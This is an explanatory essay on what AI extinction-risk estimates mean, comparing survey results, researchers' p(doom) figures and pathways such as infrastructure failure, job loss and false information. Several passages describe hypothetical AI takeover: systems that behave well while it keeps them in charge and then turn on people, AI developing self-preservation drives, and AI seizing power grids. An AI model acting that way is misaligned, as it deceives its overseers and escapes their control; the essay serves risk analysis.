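# Pathways behind AI extinction-risk estimates: infrastructure failure, mass job loss and information harms

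## What an extinction estimate leaves unsaid

In September 2026 a public argument broke out after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at "greater than 10 percent" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Which outcome does a number like that refer to, and what chain of events would lead to it?

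People who work on AI have shared such estimates for years under the informal name p(doom), short for the probability of doom. The estimates rest on judgement because AI has never caused a disaster on anything like that scale. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage from a specialist implies an expertise that nobody has, because no established field has a record of predicting such an event. That is a fair objection to precise figures, but it doesn't settle how seriously to take the risk. To judge that, it helps to separate the possibilities that the number combines. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths, ranging from people turning AI into a weapon to AI systems escaping human control. The term also covers several possible outcomes.

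### What counts as doom

Extinction means the death of every human being. A poison that filled the atmosphere at a dose nobody could survive would cause it, but a disaster that killed eight billion people and left ten thousand alive would not, unless the survivors later died out too.

In permanent disempowerment, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real say over their future for good. For example, AI systems could run the economy, the courts and the armies in a world where everyone is well fed but no vote or revolt could ever change the arrangement.

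In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but lose the industry, institutions and knowledge that civilisation depends on, and their descendants never regain them. A nuclear war could cause this if the survivors and their descendants never progressed beyond farming.

Writers on the subject call these three endings existential catastrophes. The term has a range of competing definitions, which Greaves surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. They differ, for instance, on whether what is lost is humanity's potential or the expected value of its future.

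A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover. Humanity recovered from the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 1% to 5% of the world's population, according to figures cited in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that "global catastrophe" has no single precise definition. One forecaster's "catastrophe" may therefore involve far fewer deaths than another's, and a percentage means very little unless the forecaster states how many deaths would count.

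Evidence for one of these outcomes is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, one team of modellers whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins review estimated that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. (Another team expects much less soot.) Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that people live almost everywhere, some go months without outside contact, and some have years of stored food. The regional study *No Place to Hide?* found nowhere on Earth resilient to every kind of global catastrophe, but found that isolation and self-sufficiency in food help against many of them, and that Australia is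 resilient to the widest range. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill everyone there too, as well as the crews of submarines.

Humanity could also be permanently disempowered without anyone dying, so a low death toll doesn't prove safety. Even decades of ruin don't prove that a collapse is permanent without an explanation of why rebuilding would remain impossible.

The estimates of Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, show how much a risk figure depends on the outcome it measures. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die, and a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI (Christiano, 2023). A headline could present any of the three as his p(doom), but none is the chance that every human dies. He also gave a 9% chance that most humans die for reasons other than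 a takeover, then called this "additional extinction probability" a few lines later. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, also grouped different outcomes together in September 2026, when he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The Peak quoted the phrase in *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder*.

### From a first harm to the last survivor

Extinction also requires a pathway, a chain of events that leads from something an AI system does, or something people do with it, to a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines what would have to go wrong, and in what order, for humanity to end. It does this through what it calls a failure-mode analysis, after the engineering method of listing the ways a system can fail and tracing each failure to its consequences, but it leaves out the method's scoring. The work is conceptual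 and doesn't estimate the probability of extinction.

In a simplified four-step path to extinction, an initial harm occurs, such as a power failure, it spreads worldwide, people fail to stop it, and they fail to survive or recover.

If the initiating harm is a regional blackout, it could have several origins. An AI system that manages the grid might pursue a target its designers specified badly, or a hostile group might use AI to break in. The grid company might have installed the system without proper testing, or rushed because its competitors were rushing. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish these origins because they call for different safeguards. For example, making a system obey instructions perfectly doesn't protect the grid when a saboteur gives the instructions.

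The blackout could become worldwide only through common-mode failure, a cascade, or both. In a common-mode failure, grids on several continents run the same flawed software and can all fail under the same conditions without affecting one another. In a cascade, the loss of power shuts down the telephone networks, lorries stop running as a result, and the shops run out of food. If several services fail together, that doesn't show that one failure caused the next.

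Operators respond to a failure by isolating the damaged part of the network, restarting stations by hand and taking the faulty system offline. This fails if the disruption has also disabled something they need for the repair, such as communication between crews. Switching off the AI may not help much by then, because the damage can keep spreading through the networks without it, and hospitals or water companies may depend on the AI.

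The last question is whether anyone would survive. A global blackout lasting years would make cities uninhabitable and could kill an enormous number of people. For extinction, something would also have to kill everyone who never relied on the grid, including subsistence farmers and people in fishing villages, or leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves.

Each link needs its own evidence. A demonstration that AI can black out a city is evidence about the initiating harm, but hardly any evidence about whether farmers would survive. The links need not come in strict order, and some pathways skip the disaster, as when people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they cannot take them back. The scheme cannot rank the pathways, because Sienicki and Sienicki write down functions for how capability, access, weak safeguards and other factors combine into risk but do not give them values.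 It works as a checklist for claims that a harm would end humanity, most of which cover only the first link or two.

### Putting numbers on the chain

A simple formula turns the chain into arithmetic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance that a given risk causes extinction within some period, say by 2100, as

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the initiating harm occurs, g is the chance that it becomes a global catastrophe given that it has occurred, and e is the chance that nobody survives given that it has become global. Failure to stop the harm has no letter of its own, because it is part of g. The authors match each letter to a layer of defence: prevention keeps c low, response keeps g low, and resilience keeps e low.

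The words "given that" make g and e conditional probabilities, meaning each is the chance of one event assuming another has already happened. The formula therefore holds even when the steps influence one another. If a blackout makes famine more likely, a correct e already accounts for the famine.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare a widespread power failure with the release of an engineered pandemic germ over one century.

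| | Power failure | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating harm occurs (c) | 50% | 2% |
| It becomes global, given that it occurs (g) | 2% | 50% |
| Nobody survives, given that it becomes global (e) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of extinction (p) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In this made-up world, the power failure is 25 times as likely to happen as the pandemic, and the two are equally likely to cause a global catastrophe, at 1% each. But the pandemic contributes 100 times as much extinction risk, entirely because its e is higher. If e for the power failure were also 1 in 100, the two risks would be equal.

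That is uncomfortable, because e is the number we know least about. Engineers can use the many records of blackouts to estimate c, and a few historical disasters that went global provide a little evidence about g. There is no such evidence for e, because humans have never gone extinct and, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, other species are too different from us for comparison. Gold's objection is strongest here. Two people could agree on every fact about power grids and still give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand for the chance that a blackout ends humanity.

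The formula covers extinction only. Sienicki and Sienicki use a broader version that takes in all three existential endings:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three endings once a civilisation-scale catastrophe has happened. The term after the plus sign covers futures in which humans permanently lose control without any disaster. Anyone who leaves it out assumes, perhaps without noticing, that such futures are impossible.

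### Why the pathways do not add up

Estimates for separate pathways can be added together to give a total p(doom) only if the pathways cannot overlap. Christiano's 46% is a valid total because he worded each of its three parts to exclude the others: 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for ruining the future in some other way.

Most lists of dangers include some that could happen in the same future, so their probabilities can't simply be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on infrastructure and an engineered pandemic each have a 5% chance of happening at a scale nobody would survive. If the two can never happen in the same future, the total risk is 10%. If they are unrelated, it is 9.75%, since a few futures contain both. But if both happen only when an AI system has escaped human control, and such a system would always use both, they happen in exactly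 the same futures. The total is then 5%, because adding the two figures would count each of those futures twice.

Adding separate estimates can also understate the total risk. Two catastrophes in quick succession might kill everyone when neither would have done so alone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this possibility, although their formula leaves out interactions between risks. An analyst who studied each disaster separately, assuming an otherwise healthy world, would miss it. The sum may therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which without knowing what the pathways share.

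### Direct causes and risk factors

Three routes start from systems that people rely on every day. In the infrastructure route, AI failures or AI-assisted attacks take down power, water, communications or finance, or an AI system seizes control of them. In the employment route, AI replaces so many workers that incomes, tax revenues and political stability collapse. In the information route, false or manipulative AI-made material leaves people unable to agree on facts or act together.

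Two other pathways dominate most writing on extinction and are the natural comparison. In the weapons pathway, people use AI to build or launch biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In AI takeover, AI systems seize control of the world against human wishes. Hubinger's figure belongs with takeover. City AM's article *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he judged the risk from current models to be low and worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

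A harm can add to extinction risk in two ways. A direct cause leads to extinction by itself, as a germ that infected and killed everyone would. A risk factor makes another catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of regional wars, which could damage international cooperation and so weaken the defence against many other dangers. In their formula, a risk factor raises c, g or e for another pathway.

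A risk factor is usually written as Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X), meaning that catastrophe X is more probable given factor Y than it is otherwise. The forum post *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that this inequality also implies Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y), so the probabilities alone cannot show which causes the other without an account of the mechanism. The post also notes that the same thing can be both a risk and a risk factor. A pandemic might destroy civilisation outright, or it might leave the world too weak to cope with a later catastrophe.

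A risk factor can still be important. If the power failure in the invented table has already happened, its direct chance of killing everyone is 2 in a million. If the loss of the grids also makes a pandemic twice as likely to leave no survivors, the pandemic's e rises from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. That adds 100 in a million to the risk from the pandemic, fifty times the direct figure. Entering those 100 under both "power failure" and "pandemic" would count them twice.

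ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe three ways AI might cause a global catastrophe: warfare, faster progress in dangerous science, and loss of control over a system more capable than people. They tie loss of control most directly to extinction, and their list does not include mass job loss or false information. Sienicki and Sienicki include economic and information harms, but mostly as ways that other failures spread or get worse. For example, a supply-chain shock might create shortages, or the public might no longer believe emergency instructions. Infrastructure failure is harder to classify, because an accidental grid breakdown looks like a risk factor, while an AI system's seizure of a grid to disable its opponents is already part of a takeover.

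## Surveys and statements that give a single probability

Most published estimates of AI risk combine all the pathways into one number. The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The results appeared in a preprint (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) and then in a journal article (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), both titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

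Answers from 2023 are old for this field, but AI Impacts has published nothing newer. It ran another round in 2024, and in July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that the results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour this because of fraud or job losses, without expecting anyone to die.

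### The AI Impacts questions

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022, and 15% replied. Almost all of those who replied answered a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will eventually exist, then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

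Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions at random. The basic version asked how likely it is that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another asked for the probability of the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording.

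| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

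The median answer to the basic version was 5%, meaning that half the respondents gave that figure or less. The mean was 16% because a minority gave very large numbers. A journalist could therefore accurately report either figure as the researchers' view. Most respondents to the general question (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

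Respondents gave higher probabilities when the question named loss of control of AI as the cause. The median doubled and the mean rose by about three percentage points, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction or disempowerment, and so can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, but based on the means and spreads that Grace and colleagues report, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 round showed the same pattern.

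Perhaps naming a specific cause reminds people of a danger they overlook when asked about "AI advances" in general. If so, naming other causes might have the same effect. AI Impacts didn't test a version that named a collapse of the power grid or mass unemployment, so we don't know what estimates people would have given. Without those comparisons, the 10% is poor evidence that respondents attribute most of the risk to loss of control.

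The outcome is ambiguous too, because the direct questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace says she wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. She concedes that this leaves it unclear how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. Several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, which is some evidence that extinction made up only a small part of the probability they gave. A researcher who answered 10% might have meant 1% for extinction and 9% for a world permanently run by AI systems.

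Other people tend to drop that distinction when they quote the survey. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, cites "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The number is correct, but the question also covered disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%.

### Concern about false information, inequality and work

AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% calling it a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

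Scenarios involving loss of work are near the bottom of Grace and colleagues' list, which runs from most to least concern. Automation that leaves most people economically powerless is ninth, and automation that makes it hard for people to find meaning in their lives is last. More than 30% of respondents still considered each of these a substantial or extreme concern.

The two sets of answers, even taken together, don't show that researchers expect false information to cause human extinction. Someone could be certain that deepfakes will ruin elections, call that an extreme concern, and still believe that it will kill nobody. In the formula p = c × g × e, that person would give false information a high c and an e close to zero, and their whole extinction estimate might come from engineered viruses.

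Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario can worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their data can't separate these reasons. The concern question also covers only thirty years, while the basic extinction question has no time limit. The ranking shows another reason why concern is a bad guide to extinction risk. A powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh, just below biased AI making unjust situations worse, for instance in hiring, though presumably few AI researchers think such bias is more likely to cause human extinction. To find out which scenario lies behind someone's figure, researchers have to ask directly, as they did in at least one other survey.

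People can make the opposite mistake with *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the replies concerned existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that speculative long-term risks receive.

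The survey shows that extinction is seldom an AI researcher's main worry. It doesn't show that researchers consider extinction very unlikely, because each could name only one thing. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may well worry more about fraud that is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" (4%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately, so the share of replies about AI escaping human control could be as high as 8%. It may be lower because some replies fell into several categories.

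### The dispute over the survey

Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that people who already feared AI were more eager to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues add that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and that the survey treated researchers as having special insight into the future. In their view, asking for a probability hides how uncertain and divided the researchers are.

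AI Impacts replies that its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that it offered payment so that people with no interest in the subject would answer too. Its strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who were already very worried about AI are unlikely to be in that group.

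That is good evidence that activists did not create the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the means in the table, because a fairly small number of very high answers can shift them. It also doesn't rule out that the 85% who never replied would have answered differently for some other reason. Selection could even lower the estimates, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

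The choice of respondents might change the answer considerably. Before an event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' basic question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from AI Impacts' result partly to who chose to attend. But the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years since AI Impacts' survey.

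Another complaint, that most respondents skipped the extinction questions, is wrong. Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the version with the hundred-year limit because AI Impacts gave that version to about a quarter of them and the other two versions to the rest. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Grace also calculated a worst case, in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least worried, and the median stayed at 5%.

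The two teams also disagree about the response rate for O'Donovan's survey. AI Impacts gives 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 7.6% counts everyone who opened and started the questionnaire, whereas the 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited. On either count, the great majority of invited researchers are missing from each survey.

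The wording problem is more serious. The clearest example comes from questions about automation rather than extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. For every *occupation*, it reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues accept that if small changes in a question move the answers this much, even the average answer is not an accurate guide.

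Critics also wonder whether people who write "5%" mean something far smaller. People asked for a percentage tend to think in whole numbers between 0 and 100, and few have practice with tiny probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates asked in the usual way.

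Grace answers that a person who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain as an imprecise way of writing a tiny number. The people who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

She is probably right that few respondents mistyped a tiny number. Anchoring, in which a number people have already seen influences their estimate, is harder to rule out. The lightning example may have lowered the graduates' answers, or the percentage scale may have raised everyone else's, and there is no known true value to compare them with.

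Grace makes the modest claim that the survey shows some people who work in AI worry about it ending humanity, though people used to say that none did. The claim is correct, and would be even if every individual number were very inaccurate.

### Two camps of experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) put a series of statements about AI to 111 people with experience in machine learning. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 10% responded. About two thirds of the sample were academics, and roughly one in ten were AI safety researchers, most of whom he found through a fellowship in Cambridge.

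Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" camp tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" camp expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 35% of respondents agreed that we can always switch AIs off, and 51% agreed that such drives will emerge.

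The camps are closer together than their names suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked how familiar respondents were with certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that safety advocates should start by explaining the basics.

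That assumes that learning the arguments makes people worry. The worry could easily come first, leading people to read about safety and some of them to take jobs in it. A survey taken at a single time can't show which came first. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so neither group was better informed in every area.

The camps matter more for the pathways than the familiarity scores do. Someone who believes that people can always switch an AI off has little reason to fear a takeover, so any catastrophe they expect would presumably come from human misuse or an accident. Two respondents from different camps could therefore both answer "5%" while picturing different events.

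### People who work on existential risk

People who work on these dangers professionally give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before a small meeting called the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

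The question doesn't mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or a natural pandemic, although most of the published comments are about AI. The sample leans heavily towards concern, because people who think existential risk is negligible rarely spend a career on it. One critic guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and complained that many had read the same influential memos before answering.

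The comments are more useful than the averages because they show how differently respondents defined disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on events, whether or not today's kind of humans still existed. A third thought that ceding control would probably end in extinction as well. The 25% is therefore a median of answers to several different questions.

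One comment described how extinction might happen. Its writer thought full extinction was "fairly hard" to bring about, and put most of the probability on the knock-on effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. In that example, the new technology would be a risk factor and the war would be the more direct cause.

Members of the public also distinguish loss of control from extinction when a pollster asks about each. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). About 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that humans would become unable to control AI, and 53% that AI would destroy humanity. Evidently some people expect humanity to lose control of AI but survive.

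### What named people have said

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is unusually specific, because it covers only literal extinction within ten years. He pointed to self-improving AI as the route, which leaves open whether it would kill people through the power grid, a virus or something else.

Hubinger made his statement in the same week that his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on 8 September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly, SmarterArticles reports, and headlines repeated his charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". The charge is about the companies' conduct and gives no percentage, deadline or mechanism. It could be fair even if the chance of extinction were well below Hubinger's estimate.

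Two days later Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano, who now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control is closer to the takeover that he rated at 22% in 2023, and is different from the extinction in the headline.

Lists of well-known people's estimates hide such differences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a list that ranges from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, is listed at 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25%. The list doesn't specify an outcome, date or route for any of the estimates. Christiano is listed at 46%, which is his estimate of the probability that humanity irreversibly messes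 up its future in any way.

Hinton and Amodei also gave probabilities for different outcomes. When Hinton gave his range on BBC radio in December 2024, newspapers reported it as the chance of extinction within thirty years. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, but also a dictatorship or a ruinous war. Their ranges overlap almost completely, but this is weak evidence that they agree about extinction.

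The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is one of the few to have broken his estimate into parts. In 2026 he put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also said he mostly agreed with his fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction. But Greenblatt's 25% covers the three centuries after a takeover, so the 9% is not comparable with Hubinger's similar figure for a single decade.

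Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, is one of the few people who mentioned infrastructure. In 2024 he gave a p(doom) of 50% over an undefined period. He said systems more capable than humans would probably end up running all our critical infrastructure, and called the chance of them wiping us out a coin toss. In his scenario, people give AI control of power stations and water systems, and the AI uses that control to kill them. This differs from a blackout that spreads until nobody is left, so his 50% is at least as much an estimate of takeover risk as of infrastructure failure.

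## Surveys that ask which scenario would be to blame

The most direct evidence about which routes experts have in mind comes from a survey conducted in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then asked how likely each of several scenarios was to be responsible.

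The survey went to 135 people working on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. That 56% response rate is far higher than the 15% AI Impacts got. But the respondents had already decided the danger was worth working on, so their answers are evidence of how worried specialists divide up the risk, and hardly any evidence of its size. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million could still have attributed half of that chance to war.

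### Five scenarios and a catch-all

The first and oldest scenario, "Superintelligence", is named after Nick Bostrom's book. In it, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.

Two more scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like". In one, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems behave well while doing so keeps them running and in charge of important things, then turn on people once they are capable enough, perhaps during a crisis that weakens human control. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the things people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* illustrates this with a robot policeman told to reduce the crime rate, which it does by making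 crimes harder to report.

In the remaining two scenarios, humans cause the harm. One is a war between people that becomes a catastrophe only because of developments in AI, such as AI undermining nuclear deterrence. The other is deliberate misuse outside such a war, such as terrorists using AI to invent a weapon. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

None of the five scenarios was rated clearly above the rest, with medians between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other" was 20%. (Medians don't have to add up to 100%.) The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other".

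Although the medians were similar, respondents disagreed with one another, and few thought all the scenarios about equally likely. Almost all (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. On average, answers were between 9 and 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. Clarke and colleagues calculated that this figure would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario.

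The respondents weren't sure of their answers either. Clarke and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale from 0, "completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly", to 6, as certain as one would be about a fair die. The median rating was 2, even though the instructions had told respondents to skip any scenario they had spent less than an hour thinking about.

Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, reports that respondents tended to worry slightly more about scenarios from their own field. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while those in technical work worried more about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. He estimated the difference from a graph as something like 10% against 15%.

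He also reports that respondents' median estimate of the overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, with answers from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who held the median views would therefore put the chance of an AI-driven existential war at a little over 1%, and the chance of everything under "other" at 2%.

None of these percentages is a share of *extinction* risk. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals requires only that people permanently lose some influence over the future, which everybody could survive. The definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad, covering any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a helpful AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. Clarke and colleagues intended to include such cases but later conceded that they should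 have made this clear to respondents.

About 69% of the specialists surveyed said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field, though the three scenarios in which AI systems gain control still got half of the median respondent's probability. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security polled attendees, and 43 of 59 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, attendees leaned very slightly towards *less* effort on takeover by misaligned AI. This doesn't mean they had come to consider AI takeover unlikely, because the question was about where extra effort should go, and a person could want to shift effort from a large, well-funded problem to a smaller, neglected one.

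### What respondents wrote under "other"

The five named scenarios don't include infrastructure failure, mass unemployment or false information. Any respondents who had these in mind would probably have put them under "other", which had the highest median. Clarke and colleagues published almost nothing about what people wrote there, except that most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up.

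*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) gives more detail on the free-text answers, all of which Martin was able to read. Some respondents thought that automating critical infrastructure could leave it fragile and lead to system-wide crises. Others described a gradual erosion of values, institutions and human abilities. Other answers described AI systems that meet their stated goals but cause harm nobody anticipated, AI that runs things like a bureaucracy without human oversight, and a future that is very stable but much worse than it could have been.

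So at least some specialists in 2020 had infrastructure and institutional decay in mind. Martin doesn't report how many people described each idea or how much probability they attached to it, so the 20% can't be read as the share for infrastructure.

It isn't an upper limit on that share either. Clarke and colleagues sorted their scenarios mostly by who or what causes the catastrophe, while "infrastructure failure" describes a kind of damage. A collapse of the power grid could be the crisis in which Christiano's influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, or the start of a war. Large numbers of forged videos could also start that war. A respondent who expected these events might therefore have left "other" blank. AI Impacts got higher answers when it named a specific cause, so infrastructure failure might also have received a higher estimate if it had been listed separately.

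### Martin's scores

Martin turned the survey answers into stories and scored them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, published his analysis on 6 November 2024. The thinking is probably somewhat older, because much of the research it treats as recent is from 2023. (It also dates the survey to 2019, a year too early.)

He excluded AI systems that turn against their operators and considered only catastrophes that follow from human decisions, including careless ones. These fall into four groups. The first is "War". "Totalitarianism" covers futures in which AI helps a bad regime or ideology gain lasting control of most of humanity. "Decay" covers harms that make civilisation fragile without one decisive war or takeover. Its examples include cascading infrastructure failure, unrest caused by the automation of work, and the loss of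 shared truth. The last group, futures that look fine but fall far short of what was possible, got no scores.

Each story has two scores out of 10. Plausibility measures how likely the story is compared with the others, assuming a world ten to twenty years from now in which AI is part of almost everything but has neither taken over nor changed the world overnight. For comparison, Martin would give a takeover by Christiano's influence-seeking systems a plausibility of 4. Severity is the chance that the story ends in existential catastrophe if it happens, with 10 meaning certainty. In the formula p = c × g × e, plausibility roughly corresponds to c, and severity to g and e together, though severity also covers permanent disempowerment and unrecoverable collapse.

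| Group | Story | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Unreliable AI everywhere, with a flood of false information ("Misaligned Metrics") | 7 | 2 |
| Decay | One AI company too powerful to regulate ("Monolithic Monopoly") | 6 | 3 |
| Decay | A cyberattack brings down infrastructure worldwide ("Cascading Collapse") | 4 | 4 |
| Decay | Mass addiction to AI entertainment and companions ("Heaven on Earth") | 3 | 4 |
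| Decay | AI propaganda spreads an ideology that glorifies suffering ("Hell on Earth") | 2 | 8 |
| Decay | Small groups obtain cheap weapons of mass destruction ("21st Century Visigoths") | 5 | 8 |
| Totalitarianism | China uses a lead in AI to conquer the world ("2084") | 2 | 6 |
| Totalitarianism | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and propaganda ("Silent Strings") | 3 | 5 |
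| Totalitarianism | Emergency surveillance in democracies becomes permanent ("Freedom in Security") | 3 | 4 |
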